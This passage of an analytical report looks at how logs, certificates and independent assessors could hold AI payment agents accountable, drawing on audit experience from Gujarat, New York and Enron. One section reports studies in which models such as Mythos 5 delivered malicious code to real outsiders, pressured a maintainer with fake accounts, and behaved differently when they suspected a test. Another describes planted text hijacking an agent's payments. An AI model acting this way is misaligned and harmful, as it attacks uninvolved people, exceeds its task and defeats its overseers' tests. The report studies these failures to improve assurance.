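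Four incidents are too few to measure how much logging shortens detection, and they include only false certificates that somebody eventually found. The logs were clearly better at showing the extent of the damage. They also gave browser makers evidence to act on, and by October 2018 Chrome no longer trusted any certificates from Symantec's old system. Browser makers still require audits, which cover things a log can't show, such as how an authority protects its keys.

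Certificate logs are also unusually easy to check. Google knows which certificates it ordered, so any other certificate for google.com is suspicious. A household reviewing its agent's purchases has no list to compare them against, because it let the agent decide what to buy.

### What a log reveals about people

Certificates are public documents, so publishing them exposes little private information. But a record that someone proved their identity at a hospital, a bank and a ration shop reveals a good deal about that person's week, even if it doesn't include what happened there.

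India's rules for Aadhaar originally let the authority that runs it keep these records for six months and then archive them for five years. In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar programme but struck down the archive, which limited storage to six months. It also held that the rule on storing metadata about these checks was impermissible in its existing form. At the rate of January 2025, six months of checks would produce about 17 billion records.

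A six-month retention period would have been too short for several of the discoveries in Estonia and among certificate authorities. The health data centre took more than 13 months to acknowledge its mistake, and the Fina certificates went unnoticed for even longer. But a five-year archive would be far more useful to a thief or an overreaching police force. The case for keeping records longer is stronger for an agent's purchases than for identity checks, provided the household controls the records.

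Some designs try to avoid the conflict by logging only metadata. *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*, by volunteers at the Indian software think tank iSPIRT, proposes signed receipts for what AI systems do. A receipt would record who was responsible, which model acted, what kind of operation it performed and when, but not the prompt or the output. Each user would have a different identifier on each service, making it harder to combine the records into a profile. iSPIRT also wants logs to trace liability for AI harms.

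The signature on iSPIRT's receipts would cover only the metadata, so it could be checked without the content of the message. The receipts could prove that the agent bought something from a particular shop at 6 p.m., but not whether it bought rice or whisky. In X-Road, by contrast, the Security Server signs the complete message. If the server then discards the content, nobody can check the signature, and the remaining record loses its value as evidence, according to NIIS's *X-Road Logs Explained* (2018).

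A receipt could also include a hash of the basket. A household or shop that kept the list of items could later prove that the list was the original. The hash would need a random number mixed in, or someone could guess likely baskets until one matched. Crosby and Wallach's design also lets a log's keeper delete old entries under an agreed rule, then prove that it deleted nothing else.

These techniques protect content better than they protect patterns. A receipt for a payment to a fertility clinic reveals something private even without the invoice. iSPIRT concedes that people with access to tracking data could misuse the data for surveillance, and relies on cryptography to detect and block unauthorised access. That would not have stopped the Estonian agencies that obtained bank statements, because their access was authorised.

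### Reading the log in time

Even in four days, the shortest delay in the table, an agent making one request a second could make 345,600 requests. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, but keeping logs does not by itself shorten the delay.

People can't read entries at that rate, so software has to read them first. A bank could compare each purchase with the agent's history as the entry arrived and alert the household when the agent paid a new shop or suddenly doubled its spending. If there were too many alerts, the household would start to ignore them. Cloudflare turned off some of its own alerts because it had too many. An attacker who bought ordinary groceries from the usual shop but had them delivered to another address might not trigger an alert.

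Whoever notices the problem also needs the power to stop it. Google could threaten to withdraw Chrome's trust from Symantec, and Estonia's justice ministry could cut off the police's access. A household, however, can revoke only its own agent's mandate. To stop the same faulty agent in other homes, the household has to persuade the maker, a bank or NPCI that others are affected too.

The amount a household can lose before it notices that its agent has been hijacked depends on the agent's spending cap. If the agent keeps within a cap of Rs 2,000 a week and the household notices within four days, the loss is at most Rs 4,000, even if the allowance renews in between. With the same cap, the loss could reach about Rs 16,000 if the household took as long as outsiders took to notice DigiNotar's false certificate, and more than Rs 110,000 if it took 13 months, as Estonia's health data centre did.

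## What a certificate can establish about an AI agent

A certificate might help a household choose a good grocery agent, if the household knows what the assessor examined and how. A spending cap and a log don't help with that choice. The cap limits what a bad agent can cost the household, and the log helps the household find out what the agent bought.

### The parts of a certificate

A certificate applies to whatever the assessor examined. For the grocery agent, this could be the underlying AI model, the complete product with its instructions and shopping tools, or the company that makes it. The difference matters because many makers rent the model from another company. A certificate for the model wouldn't cover the shopping tools, and the product's maker may be unable to show an assessor how its supplier trained the model.

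The standard lists the requirements the object must meet and determines what counts as a failure. An agent that spends Rs 1,900 on the wrong groceries meets a standard about budgets but not one about following instructions. The evidence may consist of documents, interviews, test results or records of real use. The assessor weighs it and issues the certificate, which should name the version examined, the uses it covers and an expiry date. During later surveillance, the assessor periodically rechecks the object and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

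A capability evaluation, by contrast, measures what a system can do, such as whether it can break into a server, and needs no pass mark. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also runs alignment evaluations. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that the evaluator in these has to determine whether a model will actually misbehave, which is closer to what the household wants to know.

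An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records and claims. It can end in a certificate or in a report without a verdict. A licence is permission from an authority, which may ask for a certificate first. A safety case is an argument, usually by the developer, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An assessor can look for gaps in that argument, whereas certification compares the system with requirements written in advance.

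### The main schemes

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a maker can sell a high-risk AI system. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring, exam scoring and CV sorting among the high-risk uses. A lender's agent that decided on loans in the EU would therefore need an assessment, while a grocery agent probably wouldn't.

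These rules don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, they will cover listed uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and AI built into already regulated products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A system that meets an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. Only one such standard had appeared by October 2026, and it covers the maker's quality management rather than the system's behaviour.

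Most makers of systems for the listed uses will probably assess their own systems. The Act groups these uses into eight areas. In seven of them, including the one that contains credit scoring, the maker does the assessment without an outside body. In the eighth, biometrics, the maker can avoid an outside assessor only by applying harmonised standards or official specifications. The share of systems that are self-assessed could be higher or lower than seven-eighths, because some areas will contain many more systems than others. Self-assessment may help a careful company find its own mistakes, and it produces documents that a regulator can inspect. But it isn't certification, because nobody outside the company has checked the system.

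Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, outside assessors certify a company's management system for AI. They look at how the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. They typically return every year and renew the certificate after three. A company could hold this certificate and still sell a mediocre agent, provided it had sound procedures for dealing with the agent's faults. Such procedures make it more likely that somebody will notice a bad update, but a household can't learn from the certificate how often the agent overspends.

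The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the AIUC-1 standard specifically for agents. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative by a single small company. According to Schellman, an audit firm that certifies agents against the standard, AIUC first helps the applicant fix gaps, then tests the agent for problems such as data leaks, unsafe use of tools and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. Schellman then decides whether the evidence meets the standard. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* similarly combines adversarial testing with an audit.

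These tests address the household's concerns much more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. A company can still satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone. AIUC also writes the standard, coaches the applicants and runs the tests, so the certificate's credibility depends a good deal on the independence of the final audit.

In the most ambitious proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), auditors would assess the developers of the most capable models as whole companies, because harm can also come from poor security or from models that a company uses only internally. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which the paper considers the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems.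 At level 2, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

A grade of this kind would be useful on any certificate, because two assessors can reach the same verdict on a grocery agent even though one inspected the maker's records and the other relied on the maker's description of them. Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model. The small company that makes the grocery agent can't arrange a model audit on its own.

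### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose an assessor puts the agent through 3,000 test purchases and it never makes a payment the household didn't authorise. The agent may still fail occasionally. If *p* is the probability that it fails on any one purchase, and the tests are independent of each other, the probability that it passes all 3,000 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The assessor can work out how large *p* could be before a clean result became very unlikely, with "very unlikely" conventionally meaning a probability below 5 per cent:

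(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The tests therefore give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. If copies of this agent made a million payments a day, the clean result would be consistent with anywhere from zero to about 1,000 unauthorised payments a day. At the average UPI payment size, 1,000 unauthorised payments a day would cost households about Rs 1.26 million a day.

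For *n* clean tests, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. To lower the bound to one failure a day at a million daily payments, the assessor would need about 3 million clean tests. A single failure among the original 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent. Software can easily simulate millions of purchases, but a person or another program must also judge correctly whether each purchase was what the household wanted.

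The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 purchases come from 100 imaginary households, each tested 30 times, and the agent always does the same thing for the same household. The assessor then learns no more than they would from 100 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 3 per cent, or 30,000 failures a day.

A value cap works without an estimate of how often an agent fails, because it applies to every payment. Statistical evidence from a certificate is most useful for failures that a cap doesn't prevent, such as payments within budget for things nobody wanted.

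### Unfamiliar purchases and deliberate attacks

The calculation assumes that the test purchases are a random sample of the purchases the agent will make in use. Suppose the agent handles ordinary product pages perfectly but buys the wrong item from 5 per cent of pages with misleading discounts. If the assessor's tests contain no such pages, the agent passes all of them, however many there are. If 4 per cent of real purchases involve misleading discounts, the true failure rate is 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2 per cent, which is twice the supposed upper bound. The rate could be much higher during a festival sale.

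A failure rate measured on ordinary pages puts no upper limit on the failure rate under attack, because an attacker chooses what the agent reads. If one particular sentence made the agent send money to the wrong account, but appeared by chance on only one page in ten million, random tests would almost certainly miss it, and it would hardly matter in ordinary use. But someone who discovered the sentence, perhaps by experimenting on their own copy of the agent, could put it on a hundred websites, and the agent would then fail nearly every time it visited one.

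Assessors such as AIUC also test the agent by attacking it. A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, which the maker can then fix, but an unsuccessful one shows only that those testers didn't find a way in with the time and methods they had.

Once the agent is in use, the assessor can draw a better sample by picking 3,000 of last month's purchases at random and asking the households whether they had authorised them. If they all correctly said yes, the 0.1 per cent bound would apply to that month's real purchases, including any that involved misleading discounts. But the evidence would arrive after the households had paid, and it wouldn't cover a new kind of attack next month.

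### When the agent changes

A certificate also loses its value when the agent changes. Even a minor update to a model can make it behave very differently. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight recent models at AISI in simulated hacking exercises. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the exercise in 60 per cent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent. This change was an improvement, but test results for either version would have been badly misleading about the other.

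The agent can change while the model stays the same. If the grocery agent's maker adds a tool that reads the household's email to find old receipts, anyone who can email the household can send instructions to the agent. The maker might also add an instruction to prefer certain shops. The household's instructions change too, and no assessor can see them in advance, so the tests have to cover a wide range.

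The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the maker described at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This spares makers from repeating the process for every small adjustment, but in most cases the maker will be the first to decide which changes are substantial.

The Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure, which has published a framework for adding AI to such infrastructure, raises the same problem about "AI Blocks", its term for modular units that perform tasks such as translation or identity verification. Biometric Update's *Center for DPI unveils framework for AI-ready nations* quotes the Centre's warning that such blocks "can change behaviour over time, making one-time approval insufficient". The Centre suggests continuous certification as one approach, and says someone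 needs to be clearly responsible for validating the blocks against stated criteria, with continuing oversight.

Brundage and colleagues describe how continuous assessment might work. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a special review, and software would monitor whatever changes from day to day.

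For the grocery agent, the certificate could include a hash of the model, the tools and the maker's instructions. If the hash changed, the certificate would be suspended until the new version passed the tests. AIUC-1 uses a simpler quarterly retest, so an updated agent could keep the previous version's certificate for up to three months. A hash would prevent this only if the maker could compute it, and a maker that rents its model may not know when the supplier has changed the model.

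Frequent retesting also makes a pass weaker evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails on 0.1 per cent of purchases has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests by luck. If its maker submits 20 slightly different versions, none of them any better, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. A maker that sees the same tests every time can also adjust the agent to pass them without otherwise improving it. The assessor therefore needs fresh tests for each version and should publish the failed attempts along with the pass.

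### Agents that notice the test

An AI model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. An incident at the UK's AISI in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret a test when the model judges for itself what is real. AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving a piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on, as was normal for these tests at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

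In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues then recreated the situation without internet access. Mythos 5 was working from a summary of its earlier progress, and they added as many as 16 pieces of evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack,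 it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. An assessor who interviews an agent about its rules may therefore learn little about what it will do in the middle of a long, difficult task.

The larger evaluation by Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

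| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

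GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a failure rate of zero, so a certificate based only on that rate would not distinguish them. But GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because of apparent practical obstacles, and it might well attack more often where attacks were easier. However, a model's written reasoning isn't fully reliable evidence of why it acted, and many runs contained a mixture of reasons.

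The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising such tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have been more willing to attack because it thought nothing was real, so its 32 per cent result may overstate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, since Mythos 5 also described a real maintainer as simulated.

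Some small experiments suggest that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test environment that tempts models to cheat. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

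Anthropic looks for test awareness inside the model as well as in what the model writes. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, in which 43 per cent of audit transcripts showed internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which readers of the results would need to know.

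Test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct description of the purpose shifted the results substantially, in the opposite direction from a wrong one. An assessor therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed safety margin to the failure rate.

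A better remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs that the models examined couldn't reliably tell from real deployment data, though newer models may be better at it. For a payment agent, an assessor could go further and work with the rail operator to set up a real shop, with a misleading product page, that agents come across during their ordinary work. There would be no simulation to notice, and the assessor could refund any household whose agent was misled. The AISI incident is a warning about testing agents among real people, but here the rail's spending caps would limit the damage.

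### What only an assessor can examine

An assessor with access to training records could find out whether an agent's maker trained it to favour shops that pay commission, which a payment rail can't reveal. The assessor could also check whether the maker had trained the agent on the assessor's own test questions. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to training processes, the internal workings of models, governance records and staff. Access to a model's internal workings could also help auditors detect test awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output.

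Assessors can also examine conduct that payment systems don't record, such as which offers the agent rejected. If the agent always ignores the cheapest shop, each payment looks normal to the bank, but the pattern is easy to see in a record of the offers available to the agent.

Assessors can also test whether an agent treats groups fairly. Suppose a lender's agent approves 33 per cent of applications from men and 30 per cent from similar women. The account aggregator that delivers the bank records doesn't learn who got a loan, and no single decision would reveal the difference. An assessor would need about 3,750 applications from each group to have a four in five chance of detecting it. Real applicants also differ in income and debts, so the assessor might instead submit pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex. Any consistent difference in the results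 would then come from the agent.

The maker's procedures can matter as much as the agent. Spending caps limit the damage from a corrupted update but don't make one less likely. An assessor could check beforehand whether one employee can send an update to every customer without a colleague's approval, and how quickly the company could withdraw a bad one.

What a certificate can establish depends on the assessor's access. Most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. An assessor with only that access could test the grocery agent on thousands of purchases but would have to take the maker's word for how it trained the agent and who can update it.

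## Whether paid assessors report what they find

An assessor with full access to the grocery agent may still have a reason not to report what it finds. The agent's maker usually chooses the assessor, pays the fee and decides whom to hire next year. An assessor known for rejecting products may soon have few clients.

Rules on independence often leave assessors with an incentive to please their clients, because even an assessor who owns no shares in a client wants its repeat business. The EU's AI Act requires outside assessors to be independent of the maker, but it generally lets the maker choose any of the approved bodies. New York City's law on hiring software excludes auditors with a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still hires the auditor.

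### When a false pass pays

Suppose a false pass is worth *g* to an assessor, mostly in future business. Let *q* be the probability that somebody discovers it, and *L* what the assessor then loses in fines, damages or the right to work. A purely selfish assessor will issue the false pass if

*g* > *qL*

Random assignment reduces the assessor's gain from a false report (*g*), because the client can't reward the assessor by hiring them again. Paying assessors from a common pool also reduces it, because the client can't make the fee depend on the result. Repeat checks by someone else raise the chance of being caught (*q*), and liability for false reports raises the penalty (*L*).

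Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that random assignment, checks on assessors' work and adequate fees work much better together. Without checks, an assessor can take a higher fee without doing better work. If clients still choose their assessors, a reputation for leniency helps an assessor win business even with some checks. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

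Reputation can also give assessors a reason to be strict, since a certificate from a notoriously lax assessor is worth little to the maker. But this protects the household only if the household can tell strict assessors from lax ones.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these measures comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to both the factory and the regulator.

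The system had strict rules. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But hardly anyone checked the reports. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly Rs 40,000. Factories paid about Rs 24,000 per audit on average, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

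The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat Rs 45,000.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received Rs 52,500 per audit, and the least accurate quarter Rs 35,000.

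A 20 per cent chance of a recheck is a stronger deterrent than it sounds because it applies to each reading. An auditor who falsified ten readings would have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that the colleges would recheck at least one.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at factories under the old system. The table compares the two groups, using approximate figures derived from the study's regression results.

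| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Under the old system, auditors tended to report figures just below the limit. For particles in chimney smoke, 73 per cent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the rechecks. The new system reduced the auditors' share to 39 per cent, still well above the 14 per cent in rechecks at the same group of factories.

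Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new one. The difference is therefore hard to attribute to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new system. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 when the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped. The improvement was mainly in water pollution.

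The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Factories seem to have changed their behaviour in response to accurate reports where they could expect punishment.

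The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible for it at once. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the benefits might shrink over a longer period if the people doing the rechecks began colluding with the auditors. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300.

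### From chimneys to software

Assessors of software have the same conflict of interest, but their work is easier to recheck in one respect. An assessor can keep an exact copy of the grocery agent for someone else to test later, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day.

Suppose the first assessor reports no failures in 3,000 purchases, and a second assessor finds ten failures in another 3,000 of the same kind. If both tested the same agent honestly, each failure was equally likely to occur in either batch, and the chance that all ten would occur in the second is 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰). This would be a good reason to investigate the first assessor, although a body that rechecked thousands of certificates should expect a few such results by chance. The agent might also have changed between the tests.

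In Gujarat, the auditor and the college measured the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same method. Most software has no agreed equivalent, so it is harder to say what the assessor should have measured. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that even New York's detailed rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

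An assessor can therefore help a client without reporting any false numbers. If the grocery agent struggles with misleading discounts, the assessor can test it mostly on plain product pages. A recheck that repeated those tests would confirm the result. A second assessor who designed harder tests might find the weakness, but the first could reasonably say that nobody had asked for them. Paying assessors for accuracy is fair only if the standard specifies the tests closely, but a maker can then prepare the agent for those tests.

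Random assignment also needs enough competent assessors and a maker willing to open its records to an assessor it doesn't know. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. For example, an assessor of a complicated agent might keep the same client for three years, with no renewal.

Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could shut factories down. Without a similar authority, a more truthful report on the grocery agent would matter only if customers read it.

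### New York's bias audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023 under Local Law 144. An employer that uses such software to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to check it for racial and sex bias, and must publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates how often the software selects people from each group, then divides each rate by the highest rate to get an impact ratio. If the software selects 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply.

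*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that in late 2023, 155 students looked for audits from 391 employers and found 18. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said it didn't apply to them.

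All but nine of the 386 published impact ratios were at or above 0.8. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) thought that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of software that the law covered and then didn't publish the audit. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, but they couldn't establish why.

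An employer has a motive to hide a bad audit result, because applicants could use it in a lawsuit. The fine for failing to publish is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for each violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An auditor's honesty doesn't help the public if the client decides who sees the report. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, had to send their reports to the regulator.

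Later evidence suggests that the auditors were more honest than they had seemed, but that their methods were weaker. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. About 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so paid auditors did report unfavourable figures, and clients published some of them. However, each audit compares many groups, and a low ratio for a small group can arise by chance.

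Some of the audits could hardly have detected bias. About 16 per cent of the reports used invented test data instead of records of real applicants. In at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could not measure how the software treats people. One auditor gave its clients' tools pass marks on various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed anything.

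Missing data were a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Suppose the software selects 45 per cent of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89. Another 30 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 30 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40/130, or 31 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.68. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.20.

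Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. That figure is an extreme case, because it assigns all the missing applicants to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

The market is also small. Eleven firms did the audits, and three of them produced more than half the reports. A small market makes random assignment harder, particularly if some firms have already advised the company that needs an audit.

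### Who checks New York's auditors

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover the two years to June 2025. The department found one problem in the 32 published audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

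The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department. Applicants would also struggle to complain about software they didn't know an employer was using, so an employer or auditor who cut corners ran very little risk of being caught.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their software. Samuel Levine, who has since become commissioner, set out an AI strategy in autumn 2026 that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

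WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department also had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More inspections would make a poor audit riskier, but employers would still choose their auditors and decide whether the law applied to them.

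### Company accounts after Enron

A defender of outside assurance could argue that New York's law and Gujarat's old system failed because they lacked proper supervision. American company audits are a good test of this argument because Congress tightened supervision of auditors after a famous failure.

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit would have put a great deal of Andersen's income at risk.

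The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The act also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the company's managers, and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. These changes made lenient auditing more likely to be caught and less rewarding, but the company still pays the auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, supported requiring companies to rotate auditors, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress didn't adopt the requirement.

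The inspections seem to have improved audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors the board could inspect. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than that from Gujarat's random assignment, but the two findings are consistent.

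Many audits are still poor. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in about 46 per cent of the audits they examined, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That doesn't mean nearly half of company accounts are wrong, because inspectors deliberately pick risky audits and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. In 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a small audit firm whose deficient work had affected more than 1,500 filings. Its staff had copied documents from earlier audits and changed the dates.

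Some of this history may now be repeating itself in security reports on software companies. According to Underhill's *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (2026), business customers increasingly rely on SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on a supplier's controls over data. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) argues that this market is making the mistakes that destroyed Andersen. That is a vendor's press release, and it doesn't establish how many of the reports are unreliable. But the supplier normally chooses and pays the firm that writes the report, which gives the firm the same incentive to please its client that Andersen had.

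Inspectors can be compromised too. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the oversight board planned to inspect. Some came from a board employee who hoped for a job at KPMG, and others from a former board employee who had just joined the firm. KPMG staff used the lists to improve the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty. Anyone who rechecks AI agents' certificates will face the same danger, because assessors most want to hire the people best qualified to do the rechecks.

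## The argument for writing rules into infrastructure, premise by premise

Letting infrastructure enforce the law is appealing when assessors depend on their clients for work and regulators have too few staff to check them, because it seems to need neither. In November 2025, a committee appointed by India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology endorsed this idea in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee saw no need yet for a separate AI law and preferred to apply existing laws, encourage voluntary commitments and add techno-legal measures where they help, so that "digital architecture enforces what law requires".

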